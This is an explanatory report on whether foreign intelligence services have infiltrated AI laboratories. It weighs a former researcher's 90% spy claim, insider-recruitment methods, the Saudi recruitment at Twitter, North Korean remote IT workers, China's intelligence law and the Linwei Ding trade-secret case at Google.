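# Foreign Intelligence Infiltration of AI Laboratories and What "No Evidence" Means

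## The claim that spies are inside AI laboratories, and what they could take

AI laboratories are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. For some years, people inside and outside the industry have suspected that foreign intelligence services have agents on the laboratories' staff. The suspicion became a public dispute in early October 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the PBD Podcast that China already has spies at the two companies. When the host, the entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David, asked how sure he was, Coxon said 90% and called it almost certain.

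### What Coxon offered, and the replies

According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), Coxon is 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI systems that improve themselves. He discussed spies on the podcast as part of that argument. Opponents of a slowdown usually say that China would catch up. Coxon answered that an American lead gives little protection anyway, because China can steal the results whenever it likes. Because the claim supported his argument, any evidence he had for it needs a close look.

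The Argentine news site Infobae gave the fullest account of the conversation. Coxon said employees talk about spies inside the companies, sometimes as a joke, though he called the matter serious. He said the companies do not run the background checks one would expect for a technology that might become a superweapon, and contrasted them with SpaceX, which works under legal restrictions. He conceded that he is not a specialist in security procedures. He named no one as a spy, and when Bet-David mentioned Mark Chen, an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he does not consider Chen one. He objected to stereotyping Chinese nationals and said he did not want a witch-hunt, although he thinks a ban on Chinese nationals will probably come.

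This is weak evidence of spies. Employees who have read about Chinese espionage would make the same jokes at a company with no spy in it. If Coxon is right that vetting is weak, a foreign service could have placed someone, but that doesn't show that one did. A pretraining researcher sees how freely colleagues share code and results, but would not normally see the files of a security investigation. Coxon described no suspicious person, incident or missing file. The Taiwanese news site UDN stated in *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* that he gave no evidence.

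Paul Triolo, a specialist in China's technology policy and cybersecurity, replied on social media that the claim seemed really irresponsible. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed his words from a report in the *South China Morning Post*. Triolo was objecting to the making of the statement, and his objection would stand even if the statement were true. One ground for it is easy to supply. By the count of the think tank MacroPolo, researchers from China make up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States, against 37% for Americans, so an accusation with no name attached falls on a very large group of people. (Antena 3 also wrote that almost 40% of the laboratories' employees are Chinese. That misreads the same figure: MacroPolo counted top researchers across the country, and did not count the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic.)

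Infobae, Antena 3, UDN and NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reported no response to Coxon from Anthropic, OpenAI or the Chinese government. The closest either company came to a response was in late November, when both made statements to the *Financial Times* about espionage in general. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, OpenAI said it treats the protection of its technology as a matter of national importance, and Anthropic said it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Anthropic's account is in tension with Coxon's remark about background checks, but it does not show whether a spy got through.

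Beijing usually responds to such claims with a flat denial. On 30 September MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had warned that a Chinese institute was funding academic research for China's Ministry of State Security, and China dismissed the warning as "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, 2026). A government would issue that denial whether or not the accusation was true, so an outsider would have learned very little from a similar response to Coxon.

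### Earlier claims of the same kind

Coxon put a number on a claim that others had already made less precisely. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that companies like his were almost certainly targets of Chinese industrial espionage. Mezha's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies* quoted him as saying that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Amodei was sure that people were trying to steal them and said that they may be succeeding. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* dropped the "may be" and reported that he assumes thefts have already succeeded. NDTV similarly made Coxon's estimate sound more certain, calling it first a "revelation" and then a "fact".

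A 2026 opinion column in Splice Today, *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*, made a claim as strong as Coxon's but gave no percentage. The columnist argued that one has to suspend disbelief to think that Beijing has *not* placed operatives in the laboratories, citing motive (a national strategy of turning civilian AI to military use) and precedent, including the conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage. Motive and precedent deserve some weight, since states have spied on strategic technologies before. But the same reasoning applies to every laboratory in every year, so it cannot establish whether a service has succeeded at a particular company.

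Spies probably have the opportunity too. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), Lohn told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that American AI companies are often upstarts with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage. He added that their business often depends on giving outsiders access to their technology on an enormous scale.

US officials have mostly claimed less than Coxon, or claimed something different. Xataka On's *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Is Reigniting an Old Concern* relayed an earlier *Financial Times* report on alarm in Washington about China using workers to take confidential information from their employers. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, called the protection of American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, in a statement that Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated”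 Recording Device In Office* (2026) reproduced, but calling it a priority does not mean the bureau has found spies in the laboratories. The White House's own accusation in April 2026, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported, concerned distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. In this case it involved sending an American model millions of queries, which does not require a spy on the staff.

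### Who counts as a spy

How plausible the 90% figure sounds depends heavily on what counts as a spy. Here, *infiltration* means that a foreign intelligence service has a person working for it, or a hidden means of access, inside an organisation. The hidden means might be malicious software on a server, with no human agent in the building. An *insider* is anyone with legitimate access, including employees, contractors and suppliers' staff. Nearly all insiders have no connection to any intelligence service.

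Coxon's 90% estimate is not extravagant if it counts one employee among thousands who occasionally answers a foreign official's questions, but it is much bolder if he meant a trained officer under cover with access to the most valuable files. He doesn't specify which he meant in any of the four reports. His estimate also covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it a stronger claim than the same estimate for one company. If the chances at the two companies were independent, each would have to be about 95% for the chance of spies at both to reach 90%.

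It also matters whom a thief works for. An intelligence service is a government body that collects secrets, and China's main civilian one is the Ministry of State Security. An intelligence service can wait for years and pay for information that will never earn a profit, and it usually wants to hide that it knows something.

Companies and institutes can indirectly serve the same purpose. They are *state-linked* if a government directs or pays them, or if they knowingly serve one. The institute in the MI5 warning, the China General Technology Research Institute, would be an example if MI5 is right. More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to projects it funded, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). An academic who took such money without knowing where it came from would have helped a foreign service, but might have stolen nothing,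 and it would be odd to call him an infiltrator.

A private thief acts for himself, perhaps to found a company or win a better job abroad. He is not state-linked merely because a Chinese company would gain from his theft. To profit, he has to show the material to an employer, a partner or an investor, any of whom could become a witness. An intelligence service can study its copy in secret, so the public record probably contains more private thieves than spies, whatever the true proportion is.

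### What a laboratory holds

*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and the company that made it cannot monitor or cut off their use of the copy. According to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, Chinese officials are privately anxious about Anthropic's Mythos, a model that they cannot get and fear as an offensive cyber weapon. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and nothing in his article is evidence of spying. But an intelligence chief who regards a model as a danger to his country's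 infrastructure has a defensive reason to want a copy, in addition to any offensive one.

Weights are also the bulkiest thing a thief could want. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. The file would fit on a pocket-sized drive, but sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours. The thief would first have to reach the machines that hold the file, and a security team could notice *exfiltration* (moving data out of an organisation without permission) on that scale.

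*Source code* includes the programs that prepare data, train the model and serve it to customers. It is mostly text and takes up far less space than the weights. Someone who stole the weights without the matching code would have to rebuild the software that runs them. The code also records many of the design choices behind a model, so it overlaps with the next kind of asset.

*Research secrets* are unpublished methods, experimental results and plans that help a rival train its own model. Amodei's remark about a few lines of code makes sense because a laboratory may run many expensive experiments to find a small change that works, and anyone can then write that change down in a minute. A list of what failed is also useful, since it spares a rival the same experiments. A researcher can memorize much of this, leaving no file transfer to detect. Research secrets may also stay valuable longer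 than weights, because the next release overtakes a stolen model, while a better training method can improve every later one. For a state with able researchers of its own, the few lines of code could easily be worth more than the weights.

*Customer data* interests states because people and companies type confidential things into chatbots. A government may want to know what a particular dissident or ministry has been asking. There is a precedent in social media. In *Espionage Comes For AI*, Bhutia recalls that US prosecutors in 2019 accused two Twitter employees of spying on users, including dissidents, for Saudi Arabia. A spy who wants one person's conversations needs only a few pages of text and no access to the weights.

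That leaves *plans and conversations*, including talks with officials. With only a microphone, a foreign service could learn when a model is due, find out its capabilities before the public does, and learn what the US government plans to do about it. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that the OpenAI conference room in which the employee allegedly hid a recorder in September 2026 regularly hosted discussions of research, upcoming products, strategy and relations with officials. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*, OpenAI reported no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, a list that omits research discussions and plans.

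### Presence, theft and benefit

Coxon treated three questions as one: whether a spy is present, whether anyone has taken anything, and whether any theft helped the other side. His 90% figure applies only to the first.

A spy inside a laboratory can take nothing important. He may have a job that gives him no access to the valuable files, or his service may want him to wait until he is promoted. Theft can also happen without a spy, through a network intrusion or a careless supplier. Coxon himself attributed a significant part of Chinese progress to distillation, which is copying a model from outside the company. So knowing whether a company has a spy doesn't settle whether it has lost secrets, or vice versa.

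Whether a theft helps depends on what the recipient can do with the material. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a US Senate committee that China is investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and meaningfully lags only in computing power, because it cannot yet make enough AI chips at home. Anthropic has an interest in this account because it has lobbied for strict limits on chip exports to China. If Chhabra is right, his account partly supports and partly weakens Coxon's claim that China's rapid progress comes from copying and stealing from the United States. Stolen weights would spare China the computing that went into training, though serving the model to many users would still take chips, and a stolen method for training with less computing power would stretch the chips China has. But a country that does not lag in talent can also discover many of these methods by itself,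 so its rapid progress is poor evidence that it stole them.

In September 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, compared Chinese companies that distil American models to a pupil who copies homework over someone's shoulder and can never get a higher mark than the person he copied from. This may hold for a rival that only copies, but a laboratory that adds a stolen method to good research of its own could surpass the laboratory it stole from.

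## How intelligence services recruit, place or pressure insiders

A foreign intelligence service can get an insider at a company by recruiting a current employee, sending someone to apply for a job, or pressuring an employee through relatives and laws in their home country. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) distinguishes spies who pose as employees from employees whose authoritarian home countries pressure them into spying. The difference matters to employers because a background check may expose an applicant's false identity, but it can't reveal a threat that an official will make to an employee's parents two years later.

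### Recruiting someone who already works there

Intelligence officers usually recruit insiders through a sequence they call the recruitment cycle. Strike Source (2020) lists its stages as spot, assess, develop and recruit, and applies them to Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty that year to acting as an illegal agent of China in the United States. Intelligence officers had used Yeo's methods for decades, though many commentators treated them as new. According to *Clearance Holders*, a guide for Americans with security clearances, officers start with many contacts and narrow them down to the one or two who may be open to recruitment. Most people they approach therefore never become spies, and many probably never learn that the contact was a recruitment attempt.

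An officer first needs to know who has access. Many people list their employers and specialities on professional networking sites. WaterISAC's *Former Clearance Holders Targeted by Foreign Intelligence Services* (2018), a summary of an FBI report, named such sites as one of the two main ways in which foreign officers approach former clearance holders. The other was contacting those who live in or regularly visit the officer's country. *CI Best Practices*, a booklet from the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, counts secretaries and executive assistants among the targets because they can see leaders' calendars and contact lists, so the best target may not be a researcher. An employer cannot see a stranger reading profiles, but it may notice a pattern if several employees report the same message from the same unknown firm.

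The stranger often claims to be a recruiter or a consultant. NCSC's *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), a bulletin from the office that leads US counterintelligence, describes a South Korean consulting firm that offered American semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour to work for unnamed clients. The firm turned out to be a front for China's army. NCSC also lists AI among the fields in which China tries to recruit American experts. An official notice reported by Defense One (2025) lists flattery, urgent requests to respond and the promise of a quick route to a job offer as signs of a false recruiter. These signs are of limited use to AI researchers, because real recruiters compete hard for them and do the same things. Checking a stranger's claims is therefore more useful than relying on suspicion. NCSC's *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025) advised staff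 to verify strangers by other means, look into the firm and get permission for any outside work.

The officer then learns what the person needs or resents. The UK government has warned that foreign officers exploit personal vulnerabilities, which can be quite ordinary. Yeo admitted with his plea that one of his recruits, a State Department employee, disliked his job and worried about money as retirement approached, and that another, a civilian on a US Air Force project, had confided that he was short of money. Officers collect such information through elicitation, which means drawing it out of someone in apparently casual talk. In one scenario from OpenAI's staff training, described in a *Wall Street Journal* report in Mint, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. A colleague may hear the same complaints as the officer, but complaints about work are so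 common that they are weak evidence of who will spy.

Building the relationship can take a long time. The Defense Security Service, which used to oversee security at US defence contractors, told employees that an intelligence service typically assesses a target carefully and cultivates them patiently before making its offer. The first conversations can be unrelated to espionage. Defense One mentions a former Navy officer who sent military data to a Chinese intelligence officer after an online acquaintance that began with talk of the stock market. A colleague could notice that someone is concealing such a relationship. ClearanceJobs' *What a Declassified KGB Manual Reveals About Recruiting Americans* (2026) notes that international contacts are normal in many professions, and advises security staff to look for relationships that someone hides, that don't fit the person's duties, or that come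 with unusual requests for information.

The officer usually makes a harmless request next. Yeo asked his recruits to write reports for supposed clients in Asia and paid some of them one or two thousand dollars. At an AI laboratory, the equivalent might be a paid call about where the field is heading. The employee has not obviously betrayed anyone, but the officer learns whether the employee will do the work and whether he tells his employer. An employer that requires staff to declare outside work could discover the undeclared work at this point.

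Once the employee has taken money and hidden it, the officer has leverage when he asks for more. If the company keeps logs and somebody reads them, it may now notice the employee opening files that his job doesn't require. Payments are harder for a company to see, since they can be gifts, consulting fees or transfers to a relative's account abroad. The conversation can also move from work email to private accounts. Recruitment is thus hardest to detect at the start, when stopping it would take the least effort, and becomes easier to detect once the employee is already taking material.

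### The Saudi recruits at Twitter

US prosecutors documented one recruitment at Twitter's San Francisco offices in unusual detail. *Criminal Complaint*, an affidavit sworn by FBI agent Letitia Wu in November 2019, traces it from the first contacts. The affidavit's account consists of allegations, though a jury later convicted one of the two employees accused.

Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. Dealing with Saudi officials was part of his job, and his early Saudi contacts would have given a colleague no reason to worry. In April 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a broadcaster's account, and Abouammo, who handled the request, invited more requests. In June he arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi "entrepreneurs", one of whom ran a charity for a member of the royal court.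 That man and Abouammo exchanged phone numbers, and the man later sent photographs of them together.

That December the official met Abouammo in London and gave him a Hublot watch, which Abouammo tried to sell for at least $25,000. Twitter's rules required employees to report any gift worth more than $100. Within a week Abouammo looked up the email address of a prominent critic of the Saudi government who had over a million followers, and he returned to the account several times by late February 2015. He also looked up a user who was impersonating a member of the royal family. His job gave him no reason to do either. A relative in Beirut opened a bank account on 3 February, and ten days later the official sent the relative $100,000. Abouammo moved some of the money to the United States in transfers of $9,963 and $9,911. He left Twitter in May but kept passing Saudi requests to former colleagues,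 and the official paid him $100,000 twice more. Wu put the total at no less than $300,000.

Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who had studied in the United States on a Saudi scholarship, was a Twitter engineer who helped keep the site running. In February 2015 Ahmed Almutairi, whose marketing company worked for the royal family, phoned him, had dinner with him and posted a photograph of the two of them, saying that Alzabarah was the only Saudi working at Twitter. In May Alzabarah flew to Washington for less than 12 hours, telling his wife that a royal's office had asked him to come. A week later he began looking up users in bulk. Between 21 May and 18 November he opened the data of more than 6,000 users, about 5,500 of them on 14 June. Saudi police had asked Twitter for information about at least 33 of the users he looked up. On 6 June he looked up four users around midday, and that afternoon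 the official saved a note about the same four in his email, including details that Twitter had not given to the Saudi police. The note is strong evidence that the data reached the official.

Wu traced no payment to Alzabarah, so an employer looking only for unexplained money would have missed him. In his private notes, Alzabarah wondered whether a Saudi reward for information about terrorism applied to him, complained that others had taken the credit, and hoped for a permanent position and for help with some matter concerning his father.

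Twitter confronted Alzabarah around 2 December 2015. He admitted accessing accounts without authorization and said he had been curious. The company suspended him, took his laptop and escorted him out that afternoon. He contacted Almutairi and another associate, spoke by phone with the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles, and left for Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter the next morning. He resigned by email during the flight. He then worked under the same official, on a team that monitored and manipulated social media.

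Wu does not explain what first alerted Twitter. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned the company, which fits her statement that FBI agents were already watching Alzabarah on the evening of the confrontation. If the newspaper was right, an outside tip exposed him, although Twitter's systems held records of six months of look-ups with no business purpose. Twitter restricted access to user data after the case.

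The FBI did not question Abouammo until October 2018. He called the watch "plasticky", valued it at $500, and emailed the agents an invoice for consulting work in 2015 and 2016. The invoice carried the address of a house that was not built until 2017. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* records that in August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, one count of wire fraud, two of money laundering and one of falsifying a record, and acquitted him on five other counts of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025), an appeals court upheld the conviction but told the judge to reconsider the sentence. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) reports that in June 2026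 the Supreme Court held unanimously that prosecutors should have brought the charge over the invoice in Seattle, where Abouammo made it, rather than in California. The ruling concerned only that charge and did not affect the jury's finding that he had acted as a Saudi agent.

### Sending someone to apply for a job

A service can also recruit someone before a laboratory hires them. *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application* (Ouellette, 2026) relays a DCSA warning that foreign services increasingly reach sensitive technology at defence contractors through ordinary business such as hiring. NCSC says that foreign regimes recruit students and recent graduates whom they can later place in the US government, and they could use the same approach at an AI laboratory. A service could recruit an able doctoral student and wait for a laboratory to hire him under his real name, with a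 genuine degree, publications and references.

Such a plan is slow and uncertain. The student has to pass very selective interviews, and the intelligence service cannot choose which team he joins. An employer might find undisclosed funding or foreign commitments from before he was hired, but his record would otherwise look like any other strong candidate's. Prosecutors have not alleged that Linwei Ding at Google or Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI took his job on a government's orders.

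North Korea places applicants on a much larger scale, mainly to earn money. Its IT workers, many of whom live in China or Russia, apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed American identities. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home beside many others, in what investigators call a laptop farm. The accomplice also installs software that lets the worker control the laptop from abroad, so the logins appear to come from an American address. Much of the salary goes to the North Korean state.

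Christina Chapman ran one of these farms from her home in Arizona. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. The US Justice Department said her scheme had used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. In November 2025 the department announced five more guilty pleas and said the schemes had affected more than 136 US companies. These counts may overlap, and they cover only what investigators found. A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that such workers earned North Korea between $250 million and $600 million a year.

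Some of the employers deceived by North Korean job applicants work on AI. In June 2025 the Justice Department said that one such scheme had given a conspirator access to export-controlled data at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A year earlier KnowBe4, a security-training company, disclosed that it had unknowingly hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team after a background check and four video interviews. The new employee's computer began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4 said it lost no data.

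Neither company is an AI laboratory. The Justice Department usually describes the employers in these cases without naming them, so its totals don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has hired such a worker. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used its model Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the work at large American companies, so an applicant no longer needs to be a competent programmer to keep such a job.

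These workers are state-linked, but most seem to want wages more than secrets. That could change quickly for someone with access to valuable code. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code and demanded money for it. Because the scheme depends on remote work, it would be much harder to use against a laboratory that meets new staff in person, checks their documents and has them collect their own laptops, although the laboratory's contractors and suppliers might still hire remotely.

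### Pressure through family and law

To pressure an employee, an official needs something the employee cares about and the official can reach. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a brief for Sweden's National China Centre, names relatives and property in China as the usual leverage over people abroad. NCSC recounts an incident that suggests this is widely understood. A Chinese student in Boston threatened a fellow student who had put up pro-democracy posters, saying he would alert China's security services so that they could go after her family. He was trying to silence her, not recruit her, but he evidently expected the threat to frighten her.

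Colleagues would have very little evidence that an employee was under pressure. He may have no grievance or unexplained money, and he has a strong reason to keep quiet. He might seem anxious or travel home suddenly, but people with sick parents do the same. The company is most likely to find out if he tells someone, which he is unlikely to do if he expects to lose his job for it.

Chinese law also imposes a duty to cooperate. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as translated in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017). They must also keep any secrets they learn about that work. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to "demand" such help in Tanner's translation, or to "request" it in the milder wording of the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence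 law and the country's future intelligence competitions*.

Commentators disagree about how much Article 7 requires. Its wording does not support the claim in The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) that it compels Chinese citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. Tanner, a specialist in Chinese policing, argued more carefully that the law moves from defence to offence. China's earlier counterespionage law required people to help stop foreign spies, while the 2017 law obliges them to help with intelligence work, which it does not define. He found no stated right to refuse. The law punishes anyone who obstructs intelligence work, and he found no clear line between obstructing it and failing to help.

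Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued the opposite in the *Financial Times*, writing that Article 7 does not authorize pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate, a site that publishes English versions of Chinese laws, argued in 2024 that the drafters may never have meant to make anyone gather information. He noted that penalties apply only to obstruction and that, under Article 11, the information agencies should collect is about conduct that endangers China and involves foreigners. But Daum thought people would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever the law requires.

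Carlsson reads the duty as covering Chinese citizens who live abroad. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, also concludes that the law applies to all Chinese citizens, though it relies on a literal reading of an English translation and does not claim to interpret the law as a Chinese court would.

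These questions of wording probably matter less to an employee in San Francisco than whether Chinese authorities can reach his family. Carlsson thinks the law changed little in practice, because even before the law Chinese citizens could not easily refuse the authorities. The Canadian paper similarly describes the law as official approval for what the services already did, including compelling citizens to cooperate. Changing citizenship does not remove the pressure either. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California.

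Article 7 applies to well over a billion people, and hardly any of them will ever hear from an intelligence officer, so it is poor evidence about any particular employee. NCSC calls China's services the most active espionage threat to the United States, but says its concern is with China's government, not with Chinese people or Chinese Americans, whom that government often victimises.

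## The criminal cases at Google and OpenAI

US prosecutors have charged two engineers, one at Google and one at OpenAI, in cases that officials linked to foreign espionage. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's trade secrets. It also convicted him of stealing them with intent to benefit China's government, but the judge later overturned that part of the verdict. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of hiding a recorder in an OpenAI meeting room, and he has pleaded not guilty. No court has found that either man worked for a foreign government.

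### What Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had permission to read their confidential designs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, more than 1,000 files in all.

The trade secrets among them described how Google builds and runs the computers that train its models. Some concerned the Tensor Processing Unit, an AI chip that Google designs. Others concerned its machines built around graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, and a custom network card that moves data between machines quickly. None of the charges involved model weights, but such documents could help a company get more performance from the chips it already has.

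News reports give different figures for the theft because prosecutors enlarged the case. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged four thefts and more than 500 files. The 2025 version alleged seven categories of trade secrets and twice as many files. The trial evidence concerned more than 2,000 pages. The dates vary too, because the uploads ran until May 2023 while the charges cover only June 2022 to 17 April 2023. The jury found that Ding stole trade secrets in all seven categories, but it did not have to decide how many files he took altogether.

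### His Chinese companies

On about 13 June 2022, just over three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology began emailing Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. The salary was 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Rongshu was a young company that wanted to make software to speed up machine learning on graphics processors, which was close to Ding's work at Google. Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, and from about December he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. On 17 April 2023, Rongshu's chief executive told investors that Ding was its chief technology officer.

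By 30 May Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to make software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He got it into MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, and pitched it to investors in Beijing on 24 November. Five days later he sent Zhisuan's chat group a document that mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company, although his contract barred outside work directly related to Google's business.

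It isn't clear whom Ding was copying files for at first. He began uploading them before Rongshu's emails, but those emails referred to an offer that Rongshu's chief executive had already made, so the two men may have been talking for some time. The indictment also doesn't describe Ding giving the files themselves to anyone in China.

### How Google missed the copying and then found it

Google had many controls that should have made this difficult. It limited sensitive documents to staff who needed them for their work and logged transfers to services such as Google Drive. It ran a data loss prevention system to monitor material leaving the network. It also compared badge scans with network logins, to catch an account being used in one place while its owner's badge was scanned in another. Staff who travelled to China automatically lost some of their network access.

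The limits on access did not stop Ding because his job gave him access. He copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors say this method helped him evade immediate detection. Google's records of his network activity included the uploads, but the company found them only when it searched his history in December 2023. Prosecutors did not say whether Google knew that he had spent the previous winter in China.

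Ding was in China again on 2 December 2023 when he uploaded more files, this time to a second personal account. Google noticed, though the indictment does not explain how. On 8 December, Ding told a Google investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving Google. He signed an affidavit stating that he had permanently deleted every copy, but did not mention the earlier files or his companies. At Ding's request, a colleague scanned his badge in California on 4, 6 and 8 December to make it look as if he was at the office.

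Google left his network access in place for another three weeks. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing on 14 December and resigned on 26 December. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after swearing that he had no copies.

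Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at the investor conference in Beijing. The indictment does not name Google's source. Google then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The first was more than 19 months old and the last almost eight months old. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

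### What the espionage charges required

Prosecutors charged Ding twice for each of the seven categories, once with theft of trade secrets and once with economic espionage. For theft, the jury had to find that he meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than Google, and that he knew or intended that this would injure Google. For economic espionage, it had to find that he took, copied or possessed the secret intending or knowing that the offence "would benefit any foreign government, foreign instrumentality, or foreign agent". A foreign instrumentality is, roughly, an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors, so a private Chinese company does not automatically count as one.

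Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the economic espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused in 2025, and Courthouse News quoted his reasoning that the law requires no such involvement. Someone could therefore be guilty without ever having spoken to a foreign official, so even a conviction that stood would not have shown that China's government asked Ding for anything.

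Much of the prosecutors' evidence about the Chinese government came from late 2023. In November, Ding circulated a presentation citing Chinese policy on AI. In December, he prepared an application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China build computing infrastructure at "the international level". A memo from the same month described Zhisuan's plans to market its services to government agencies and universities. The Justice Department said the trial evidence also showed that Ding intended to help two state-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued prosecutors had no evidence he meant to use the copied documents for his start-up or for the Chinese government.

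The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, the day after closing arguments. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, and said he had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". The second claim went further than the charges, which required only an intended or known benefit.

Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. He had already questioned that part of the case at a hearing in May and again afterwards, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. His ruling depended largely on timing. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence was insufficient to prove that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted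 of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that by the last months of 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria also saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. MLex reported that he called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence for one element of the crime.

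In December 2023, Ding uploaded more files and downloaded the stolen ones to his own computer. He was also seeking state customers that month. But every count in the indictment ends in April 2023. If prosecutors had also charged the December acts, the question of intent might have been harder to decide.

Ding's acquittal for lack of evidence means that he is no longer a proven case of economic espionage, which is how the Splice Today columnist used him when arguing that Beijing must have people in the laboratories. The acquittal does not rule out that a Chinese official took an interest in him. It is still proven that Ding, an engineer with Chinese business partners, stole trade secrets, but that fits a private thief at least as well as a spy.

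### Sentence and appeal

The seven convictions for theft stand. In June, Chhabria refused to overturn them or order a new trial, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, but the judge thought it did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

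Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department also sanctioned his business network, which consisted of five Chinese entities according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). The sanctions were a government decision, not a court finding, so they do not establish what prosecutors failed to prove on the espionage counts.

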